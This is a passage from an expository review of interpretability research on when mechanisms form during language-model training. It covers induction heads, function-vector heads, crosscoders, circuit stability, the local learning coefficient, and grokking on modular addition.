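The models' predictions changed as the algorithm would suggest. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". This error is more informative than the improvement because fewer kinds of learning would produce it.

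The timing evidence is much better for the small models than for the large ones. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each small model, one every 50 steps, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model, at doubling intervals. In four of the six full-scale models, the relevant checkpoints fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only one lies inside the window in which the change occurred, so we cannot tell from these data whether the heads or the behaviour changed first.

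Each model was also trained only once, and all models with the same dataset received the same examples in the same order. Repeating the experiment on books alone gave similar results, so a particular stretch of data is unlikely to have caused the transition. The learning rate is harder to rule out for the small models, because it was still increasing for the first 1.5 billion tokens and their transition came at about 1 to 3 billion.

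Olsson and colleagues identify a more serious alternative, which is that the models may have learned at this point to combine attention heads across layers in general. That would allow induction heads to form, along with other mechanisms that contribute to in-context learning, so the dates would match even if induction heads caused only part of the improvement.

### Moving the date and removing the heads

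To go beyond timing, the team changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In the "smeared key" design, the key at each position j is a mixture of its own key and the one before it:

kⱼ ← σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Training sets α separately for each head, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The key at "Patel" can now include "Mrs" without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction.

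One-layer models with smeared keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lacked. In two-layer models, smeared keys made both induction heads and in-context learning appear earlier than in ordinary models with the same training. This is strong evidence against a cause that both kinds of model share, such as the training schedule. It is weaker evidence that induction heads are the cause, because smeared keys make the preceding token available to every head and could help other mechanisms too. The team tested the design only in models with one and two layers. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms.

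Context length can also affect when induction heads emerge. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context should make it take about four times as long. If this holds in ordinary language models, changing the context length would be another way to shift when induction heads emerge and check whether in-context learning shifts too.

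The strongest causal evidence in the Anthropic study comes from ablating heads one at a time in the small models, at checkpoints throughout training. In models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads, from the beginning of the transition to the end of training. For most other heads, removal increased the in-context learning score, apparently because the damaged models predicted worse overall and so had more to gain from context.

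In these tests the team froze all attention patterns at their values in the intact model, so removing a head could affect what later heads copied but not where they attended. Previous-token heads contribute to induction mainly by changing where the induction head attends, so this method would miss most of their contribution.

The results for small models with MLPs are less clear, because an MLP can combine the outputs of several heads. Removing one head may disrupt that combination even if the head was not itself performing in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the full-scale models. They rated their best evidence as follows.

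| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Their remaining arguments support the claim about large models but don't prove it. They had worked out from the weights of a two-layer model how its induction heads operate, and the same matching method could in principle apply to meanings as well as exact tokens. They also argue that large models probably work like small ones because measurements of the two look so similar.

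Some heads in the largest model are consistent with this account. One that met the definition of an induction head on random tokens also attended to the corresponding words when the model processed the same sentence in English, French and German. Another helped to sort pairs such as "March fish" and "blue cherry" into four categories, with about 65 percent of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. These cases also show that a head identified by its copying may do something more abstract on real text, so removing it does not isolate the effect of copying.

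Ablations in newer, fully trained models support a causal role for induction heads in tasks close to copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic sequences whose structure they had to learn from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect.

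### In-context learning that fades

Knowing that a mechanism and a behaviour appeared at the same time is not enough to tell whether they persist together. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues tested how long in-context learning lasts. They trained transformers on synthetic data that a model could predict either from examples in the prompt or from associations stored in its weights. In-context learning appeared first and later disappeared as the models came to rely on their weights. The reversal was not visible in the training loss, which fell throughout.

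The finding held across a range of model sizes and datasets, but all the data were designed to make both strategies work. Ordinary text keeps introducing new names and phrases that a model cannot have stored, which may explain why the score in the Anthropic study stayed level. Even so, a complete comparison should date a behaviour's decline as well as its rise, and should define onset relative to the highest score, because the final score may be back near zero.

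A score can also stay flat while a model is changing. In the Anthropic study, the models kept getting better at predicting the 50th token, so keeping the same advantage at the 500th may have required additional mechanisms. The score was also about the same for small and large models, because large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score does not measure. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the time of the transition than for the end of training.

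### Few-shot learning and function vectors

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is performing a task from a few examples in the prompt. A prompt might give ten words with their opposites, then an eleventh word for which the model must supply the opposite. The Anthropic team chose their loss-based score as a more general measure. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared few-shot performance with this score and found that the two depend on different attention heads.

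Their alternative to induction heads is function-vector heads. A function vector is a representation of a task, such as "give the opposite", made from the outputs of these attention heads. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

To find these heads, the researchers average a head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts so the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the saved average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer.

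Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model, they took the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the rest. However, a typical function-vector head still had a higher induction score than at least 90 percent of all heads, and vice versa. Removing the strongest induction heads could therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

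This overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads affected the results. When the researchers ignored it, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. They then repeated the test but kept the top function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did little more damage than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The difference between the two types' effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

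By contrast, the loss-based score depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. These results therefore support the Anthropic account more strongly for the behaviour that Olsson and colleagues measured than for few-shot learning.

In Yin and Steinhardt's models below 160 million parameters, removing either type of head affected the loss-based score no more than removing random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the large effects that Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found in their small models. Yin and Steinhardt replaced groups of heads with their average outputs and let attention patterns change, while Olsson and colleagues set single heads to zero and kept the patterns fixed. The two teams also used different models, and neither study shows which of these differences explains the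 conflicting results.

### When the dates point to the wrong mechanism

Yin and Steinhardt also examined seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared and kept improving gradually.

In the finished larger models, few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, which emerged some 15,000 steps after induction heads. A researcher with only the dates above would credit it to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may have produced the first gains and function-vector heads the later ones. Ablating both types at an early checkpoint, such as step 2,000, would help to test this.

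The two dates also come from different kinds of measure. The induction score measures where a head attends, regardless of how the rest of the network uses its output. The function-vector score measures a head's effect on the model's answer, so it can rise only once later layers can use the head's output. Part of the gap between steps 1,000 and 16,000 could reflect development in those layers.

Many heads that ended training as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. Tracking individual heads revealed this pattern, which the average dates could not show. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism from which the more effective function-vector mechanism develops. But some function-vector heads had low induction scores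 throughout training, which counts against this explanation.

Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether these heads never switch but carry out induction and another mechanism at once. If so, function-vector heads that do little induction should matter less, but removing them still did substantial damage. Neither explanation fits all the evidence, and observing a normal training run cannot settle whether function-vector heads need induction heads to form. They propose testing this by removing induction heads during training. A 2024 study by Singh and other colleagues took a related approach by clamping activations during training.

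### Finer dates for several behaviours

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, is the most detailed attempt to put these events in order. It uses public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Dong defines onset as the first step at which a score crosses 0.5, interpolating between checkpoints on a logarithmic scale.

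Dong first compared the timing of one part of the induction mechanism, the previous-token head, with that of the whole. In five Pythia models, the induction score crossed the threshold at about 1.24 times the training step at which the best previous-token head crossed it. He fixed this ratio and used it to predict the onset of induction in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5 percent. With other thresholds and interpolation methods, the median error ranged from 4.4 to 13 percent.

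This is a real lead-lag test, because Dong fixed the ratio before he measured the new models. But five of the six were versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, so they were similar to the models he had used to calculate it. A one-billion-parameter OLMo model gave almost the same ratio, which is better evidence that it generalises. Both measures are internal, however, so the test predicts when the mechanism will form, not when behaviour will change.

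Dong also reports that the mechanism came before the behaviour in all 15 pairings of a model and a task. The ratio between their dates was 0.93 to 0.97 for in-context learning on real text and 1.27 for strict copying. If both ratios are the step at which the behaviour crossed its threshold divided by the mechanism's step, in-context learning on real text came slightly before the mechanism, which is hard to reconcile with the mechanism coming first in every pairing. It is safer to conclude that in-context learning on real text and the mechanism appeared at nearly the same time.

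The spacing of the checkpoints supports that caution. The Pythia models with 410 million and one billion parameters crossed the threshold on a few-shot task that required inferring labels from examples at about steps 3,900 and 3,800. Dong puts this at roughly five times the onset of induction, which implies that induction heads formed at around step 800. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so differences of a few percent in onset for these two models depend on interpolation within that gap. The later date for strict copying could also be partly due to the scoring, if the test gives no credit for partly correct copies.

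The few-shot task's lag is too large to be a product of interpolation. It also varied with model size. The 160-million-parameter model reached the threshold only at about step 12,400, and the 70-million-parameter model never did. In Yin and Steinhardt's study, few-shot accuracy began to rise at around step 1,000. These results do not conflict, because the studies used different tasks and a score begins to rise before it reaches 0.5. The same Pythia models can therefore appear to acquire in-context learning at the same time as their induction heads, thousands of steps later, or not at all, depending on the task and the criterion.

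## Following features, circuits and loss geometry through pretraining

Olsson and colleagues could tell when induction heads formed because they already knew what these heads do. Researchers have no such description in advance for most of what a language model learns during pretraining, its initial training on general text. They have followed this learning by extracting thousands of features at once, searching for a task's circuit separately at each checkpoint, and measuring the shape of the loss around the current weights.

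### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes in the activations of several checkpoints on the same token and describes them all with one list of feature strengths. Researchers therefore don't have to match features between separately trained autoencoders.

Let a_c(x) be the activations at checkpoint c on token x. The crosscoder calculates the feature strengths f(x) and uses them to reconstruct the activations at each checkpoint:

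f(x) = σ(Σ_c E_c a_c(x) + b)

â_c(x) = D_c f(x) + d_c

Here σ sets most strengths to zero, E_c and D_c are the encoding and decoding matrices for checkpoint c, and b and d_c are constants. Training minimises

Σ_c ‖a_c(x) − â_c(x)‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x) · ‖D_c,ᵢ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features. Ω approximates the number of active features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. D_c,ᵢ is the direction that feature i contributes at checkpoint c, and its length is the feature's decoder norm.

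The norm of a feature's decoder vector at each checkpoint shows when the feature appears. The feature's strengths are the same for all checkpoints, so only its decoder vectors can differ between them. If the feature has no counterpart at step 500, a long decoder vector there would worsen the reconstruction and add to the penalty, so training shrinks that vector towards zero. Suppose the norms at steps 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 are 0.02, 0.1, 0.6 and 1. With a threshold of 0.3, the feature appears between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

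Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on one middle layer of each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. Some features were already present in the untrained network, as expected from the work on sparse autoencoders and random weights. These dipped and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most other features began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually, and most lasted for over 60 percent of the checkpoints.

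The loss fell rapidly before step 1,000, so the models had already learned something by then. Ge and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in ordinary text. The predictions came to match both early in training, as the loss approached the lowest level achievable from those frequencies alone. The team infers that a "statistical learning phase" precedes a "feature learning phase". This is a useful match between the models' outputs and internals, but the only evidence for it is timing. The team also likens the two phases to the fitting and compression phases of information-bottleneck theory, but this adds little support because later work criticised how researchers measured compression.

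More complex features tended to peak later. A language model rated 100 features for complexity, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, so peak time accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

In the larger model, most features that respond to the previous token arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the two-head algorithm, but Yin and Steinhardt dated induction heads in Pythia models to around step 1,000. Both dates could be right, because a head may attend to the correct earlier token long before a middle layer has stable features for the many kinds of text in which repetition occurs. If so, there would be no single internal date for induction to compare with behaviour.

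### Connecting features to task scores

To connect features with performance, Ge and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "The teachers near the desk" and "The teacher near the desk". For each feature they estimated

attribution = [fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̃)] × ∂m/∂fᵢ

where x is the original prompt, x̃ is the altered one, and m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb. The first factor is the change in the feature between the two prompts, and the second is how sensitive the preference is to that feature. Because the sensitivity may itself change between the prompts, they averaged it over several points along the way.

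Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Three different features were the largest contributor at different points in training, so the way the model solved the task kept changing. At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few tens of features from the smaller model destroyed performance, and keeping only a few tens restored it. The same was true for an induction task and for a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence.

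This is better evidence than matching dates, because at each checkpoint an intervention connects the features to the score. Ge and colleagues also claim a causal connection between the evolution of features and performance, but their experiments do not support this stronger claim because they did not prevent any feature from forming.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared two or three checkpoints at a time in one-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, a multilingual model. They defined a feature's indirect effect (IE) as the amount by which setting it to zero raises log p(wrong) − log p(correct). A positive effect means that the feature was helping. Like Ge and colleagues, they estimated these effects from gradients. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the effect:

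RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|

A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at three checkpoints therefore matters mainly at the last one. An older measure, the relative decoder norm, applies the same calculation to decoder norms. It shows which checkpoints contain a feature, while RelIE shows at which checkpoints a particular task depends on it.

On BLiMP's subject-verb agreement tests, Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50 percent after 128 million tokens to over 90 percent after 4 billion, and stayed level until 286 billion. The features behind this accuracy kept changing. Many features were important at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but many others mattered almost exclusively at one of the two. Early features often detected a particular word fragment, such as "-ans". Later ones detected whole grammatical classes, such as prepositions or nouns derived from verbs.

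BLOOM showed a similar pattern across languages. Its accuracy was about the same after 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, but by the later checkpoint the languages shared many more of their ten most important features. The increase was largest among languages written in Latin script. Much of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets.

Steady accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped changing. But the mismatch between features and behaviour may be limited to accuracy, because the probabilities the model assigned to answers might have kept changing along with the features.

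RelIE uses absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same score as one that helps equally at both. Bayazit and colleagues also chose checkpoints at which accuracy or activations had shifted, so their comparisons are not independent evidence of when those changes happened. They acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusions, that labelling features is partly subjective, and that gradient estimates do not guarantee a causal effect.

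### How a crosscoder can mislead

The height of a decoder-norm curve is arbitrary, because doubling the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors and halving its strengths leaves the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which applies a crosscoder to a model's output weights instead of its activations, therefore treats only the shape of the curve as meaningful. Ge and colleagues plot each curve scaled to a maximum of 1, which makes the timing of features comparable but also makes a weak feature look as prominent as a strong one.

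Sharing the strengths across checkpoints can also distort the dates. Suppose a late checkpoint represents "plural subject" and an early one only distinguishes words that end in "s". The crosscoder calculates the feature's strength from both checkpoints, and the two properties often occur together. It can therefore use the late model's feature to reconstruct the early model's activations, and the decoder norm would then make "plural subject" appear too early. Conversely, if a feature gradually comes to respond to different tokens, one shared list of strengths cannot represent the change, and the crosscoder may show one feature disappearing and another appearing.

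Activations can also grow during training, and unless researchers rescale them, decoder norms may grow for that reason alone, much as activation size distorted the measure of probe fragility. Bayazit and colleagues found that crosscoders trained on checkpoints far apart had more features that never became active and somewhat larger reconstruction losses. Since each team examined only one middle layer, a feature that seems to disappear may have moved to another layer.

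### Finding the circuit again at each checkpoint

A circuit can cover the whole path from input to output. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They also tested the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Their four tasks were simple enough for small models to perform.

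| Task | Example prompt | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | When Anna and Tom left work, Anna gave the keys to | Tom |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is a great cook, isn't | he |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from 1732 to 17 | Any number above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

For each prompt, the team made an altered version that called for a different answer. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components mattered. Then they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from the altered prompt.

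Most models learned each task after a similar number of tokens, whatever their size, and the relevant heads emerged at about the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the indirect-object task, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement in behaviour. In Pythia, that range corresponds to roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000, just after most of Ge and colleagues' features began to form. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to do the greater-than task followed immediately.

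Tigges and colleagues are "reasonably sure" that these heads were responsible for the improvement. The heads' importance in the circuits supports this, but circuits and behaviour agree partly because the method defines a circuit by how much of the model's performance it preserves. As the team acknowledges, a circuit found before the model can do the task therefore means little. The team also scored only heads that belonged to a circuit, so a mechanism that was largely complete but did not yet affect the answer would be hard to detect.

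After the models learned the tasks, individual heads kept changing roles while performance on the tasks stayed steady. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. A successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a series such as the days of the week, lost that function late in training while another head gained it.

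The team also tested whether the algorithm had changed. In the finished model, some heads detect the repeated name in the indirect-object prompt. S-inhibition heads use the output of these heads to steer the name movers away from that name, and the name movers copy the other one. Copy-suppression heads also lower the probability of the repeated name. For each step of the algorithm, the team disabled the heads responsible and divided the effect by that of disabling every head that could have influenced the same target. The ratios were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that produce the final answer. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the ratios stayed stable from when the circuit formed to the end of training.

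For this task, internal and behavioural accounts agree at the level of the algorithm. A researcher who tracked only the name mover in layer 4 would conclude that the mechanism had vanished at 30 billion tokens while the behaviour survived. Summing the scores of all heads with the same function is safer but can still mislead, since the total successor-head score also declined while greater-than performance did not. Barez and colleagues describe a related problem with timing. Many heads may each change gradually and together produce a sharp change in behaviour, so the absence of a sudden change in any one head does not count against a mechanistic explanation.

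Describing a mechanism at a higher level risks making the description so vague that it fits almost any network that does the task. Tigges and colleagues avoided this by using ratios that would have fallen if the model had begun to depend on other routes. But they derived the steps from the finished model and tested stability only for indirect object identification, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Individual heads still matter for interventions, because ablating the layer 4 head at 20 billion tokens would be a different experiment from ablating it at 40 billion.

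### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate the loss landscape is near a given set of weights, meaning how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. Computing it requires no prior knowledge of a feature or task.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so making ε 100 times smaller makes this range 10 times narrower. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum, and the range becomes only about 3 times narrower. In general, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks approximately as ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, where λ is the LLC. The LLC is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Adding a weight that has no effect on the loss leaves the LLC unchanged. A low LLC therefore means high degeneracy, and researchers also interpret it as low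 complexity.

Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling:

λ̂(w*) = nβ(E[ℓₙ(w)] − ℓₙ(w*))

Here w* is the saved weights, ℓₙ is the average loss on n examples, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. Starting from w*, a program takes many small, noisy steps that tend to lead towards low loss, while an additional pull keeps the weights near w*. E[ℓₙ(w)] is the average loss over these steps. The less the loss rises on average, the more degenerate the landscape. For a loss of w² and a negligible pull, the average loss is 1/(2nβ), so the formula gives the correct value of 1/2.

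Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the LLC to divide training into stages. Their reasoning comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics in which the preferred region of weights is roughly the one that minimises nℓ + λ log n, where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the loss and λ is the LLC. If a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but an LLC 10 higher, the simple solution is preferred until n reaches about 9,100, after which the complex one is preferred. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, so this analogy motivates the method but does not prove that it works.

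The team estimated the LLC at successive checkpoints and placed a boundary wherever the smoothed curve levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model's outputs and internals within each stage. One of their models was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs.

| Training steps | Change in outputs | Change in internals |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions approach the frequencies of token pairs | None reported |
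| 900–6,500 | Better prediction of common three- and four-token sequences | Information about position becomes important |
| 6,500–8,500 | None reported | Previous-token heads strengthen |
| 8,500–17,000 | In-context learning improves | Induction heads form |
| After 17,000 | None found | None found |

Also in the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same part of the residual stream before outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. In the third stage the LLC fell, although it rises in the theory's standard examples. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may explain the fall, but they did not establish the cause.

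Their other model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs, which a loss curve for typical data would not show. Meanwhile, the LLC fell and many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. The model's output came to depend on only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which may partly explain the fall in the LLC. The team found no significant change in the last stage, as in the language model.

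The LLC can thus reveal a change that does not show in the loss, but researchers then have to work out what changed. Repeating the training with other seeds gave similar stages, which suggests that the boundaries between them are meaningful. But the team looked for matching changes after drawing the boundaries, using many measures, and each stage was long enough to contain several developments. A comparison with randomly placed boundaries would show how often such matches occur by chance. The LLC is also strictly defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one.

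The title of the published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, replaces "Drives" with "and". The new wording fits the results better, because Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal connection to future work. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happens.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies small agents that learn by trial and error to reach a goal. Across 25 seeds, the LLC typically changed in steps while the size of the weights rose smoothly, so growing weights alone do not explain the steps. LLC estimates based only on situations with the goal in the top-left corner, which differed from the mix used in training, varied much more within phases and between seeds. Stage boundaries identified from the LLC may therefore depend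 on the data used to estimate it.

### Stages in brain fit, probes and benchmarks

Internal measures of the same model can disagree with one another as well as with behaviour. In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) compared three measures in OLMo-2, OLMo-0724 and the Japanese-English model LLM-jp, each with about 7 billion parameters. For the first, brain-encoding fit, they gave the models written descriptions of scenes from films that six people had watched in a brain scanner. They fitted a linear map from the models' activations to the recorded brain activity and tested it on unseen parts of the films. The second measure was benchmark accuracy, and the third was a kind of reverse probe, which predicts activations from the correct answers to benchmark questions.

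| Tokens of training | Brain fit | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 to 10 billion | Rises sharply | Rises sharply |
| About 10 to 300 billion | Falls | Stagnates |
| Over about 300 billion | Rises slightly | Rises sharply |

Probe scores also rose sharply in the last period. The pattern appeared only in languages that a model had learned well, which were English and Japanese for LLM-jp and English for the OLMo models. This comparison across languages makes it less likely that the pattern is an artefact of the brain recordings.

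The first rise in accuracy probably has little to do with knowledge. Nakagi and colleagues attribute it to the models beginning to follow the task's instructions. Because they scored answers by exact match, a model that starts to reply with one of the option letters on a four-option test can go from 0 to 25 percent by guessing. The apparent agreement with brain fit in this period could therefore reflect a general improvement in handling text. The OLMo models had no public checkpoints from before 1 billion tokens, so their starting level is unknown.

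The main comparison used brain data from one participant and later layers that had changed a great deal between checkpoints, although neighbouring layers gave similar results. The decline in brain fit was uneven, and fit still improved in some parts of the temporal cortex. The study had 18 to 28 checkpoints per model and no interventions, so it supports only a loose match between broad periods of training. The last of those periods begins at about 300 billion tokens, where Pythia's training ends. If Pythia would have followed the same course with more training, crosscoder and circuit studies of its checkpoints could not have detected the final change.

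## Predicting the output curve from the mechanism: modular addition

In the language-model studies so far, researchers knew only part of the mechanism they were following. For small networks that learn arithmetic, they can work out almost the whole computation and derive the expected outputs from it.

The usual task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

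### Grokking

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on tasks of this kind soon answered every training question correctly but failed on unseen questions. After a long period with no visible progress, the networks abruptly began to answer the unseen questions correctly too. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reproduced grokking in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP units. They trained it on 30 percent of the questions, about 3,830 pairs of numbers, using all of them at every step. Training accuracy quickly reached 100 percent, but accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 steps.

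The team also used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and so penalises solutions that need large weights. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network never generalised. When trained on 60 percent or more of the pairs, it generalised at once, but with 10 or 20 percent it had not generalised after 40,000 steps.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It does this at several frequencies, wₖ = 2πk/113, where k is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes around the circle. For inputs a and b, the computation at each frequency w has three steps.

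1. The network looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply and combine these values, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).

The cosine is largest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. The network adds up the cosines for all its frequencies to get the logit of c, the raw score that it converts into a probability.

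An ordinary clock face, with a modulus of 12 and 30 degrees per hour, is small enough to work through by hand. Take 9 + 5. The angle for 9 is 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The angle for 5 is 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give

cos = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the position of 2. The score for c = 2 is 0.5² + 0.87², which rounds to 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

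With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are much closer together, so a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the next best. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the score at each frequency for the correct answer and two wrong ones.

| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
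|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| Wrong by 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

An answer that is wrong by 8 scores almost as high as the correct one at frequency k = 14, but its score at k = 35 is strongly negative. Only the correct answer gets the maximum score at every frequency.

The evidence for this algorithm is unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with that sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the rest of the logits is mostly noise. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made performance substantially worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Of the 512 MLP units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines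 and cosines of one frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula raised the loss by only 3 percent.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Once the team knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. They built two progress measures for this. Barak and colleagues had introduced the term in 2022 for quantities that improve smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour.

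Both measures start from the logits for all 12,769 pairs. For each candidate answer c, these logits form a grid with a along one side and b along the other. A Fourier transform rewrites the grid exactly as a sum of waves, which can be sorted into three parts:

logit(a, b) = constant + K(a, b) + R(a, b)

K contains the 20 waves the algorithm uses. Each is the product of a sine or cosine of a and a sine or cosine of b, which gives four waves at each of the five key frequencies. R contains all the other waves.

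Restricted loss is the loss computed from the constant and K alone. It measures how well the network would perform if it used only the general algorithm.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs computed from the constant and R, without K. It shows how well the network would do on those pairs without the general algorithm, and so how much it still relies on memorisation. The reasoning is that a memorised list of 3,830 answers has no regular period, so it should be spread over thousands of waves, and removing 20 of them should hardly affect it.

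With these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases.

| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, training loss and test loss were flat, so someone who saw only those two curves would conclude that the network had stopped learning. The rise in excluded loss shows that the network was replacing its method for questions it already answered correctly. The total size of the weights also fell in this phase, which suggests that weight decay was driving the replacement.

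Four more runs with other seeds went through the same phases. All five had finished memorising by about step 1,400, but the later phases began at different times, and each run ended with its own set of frequencies.

### Why accuracy jumps

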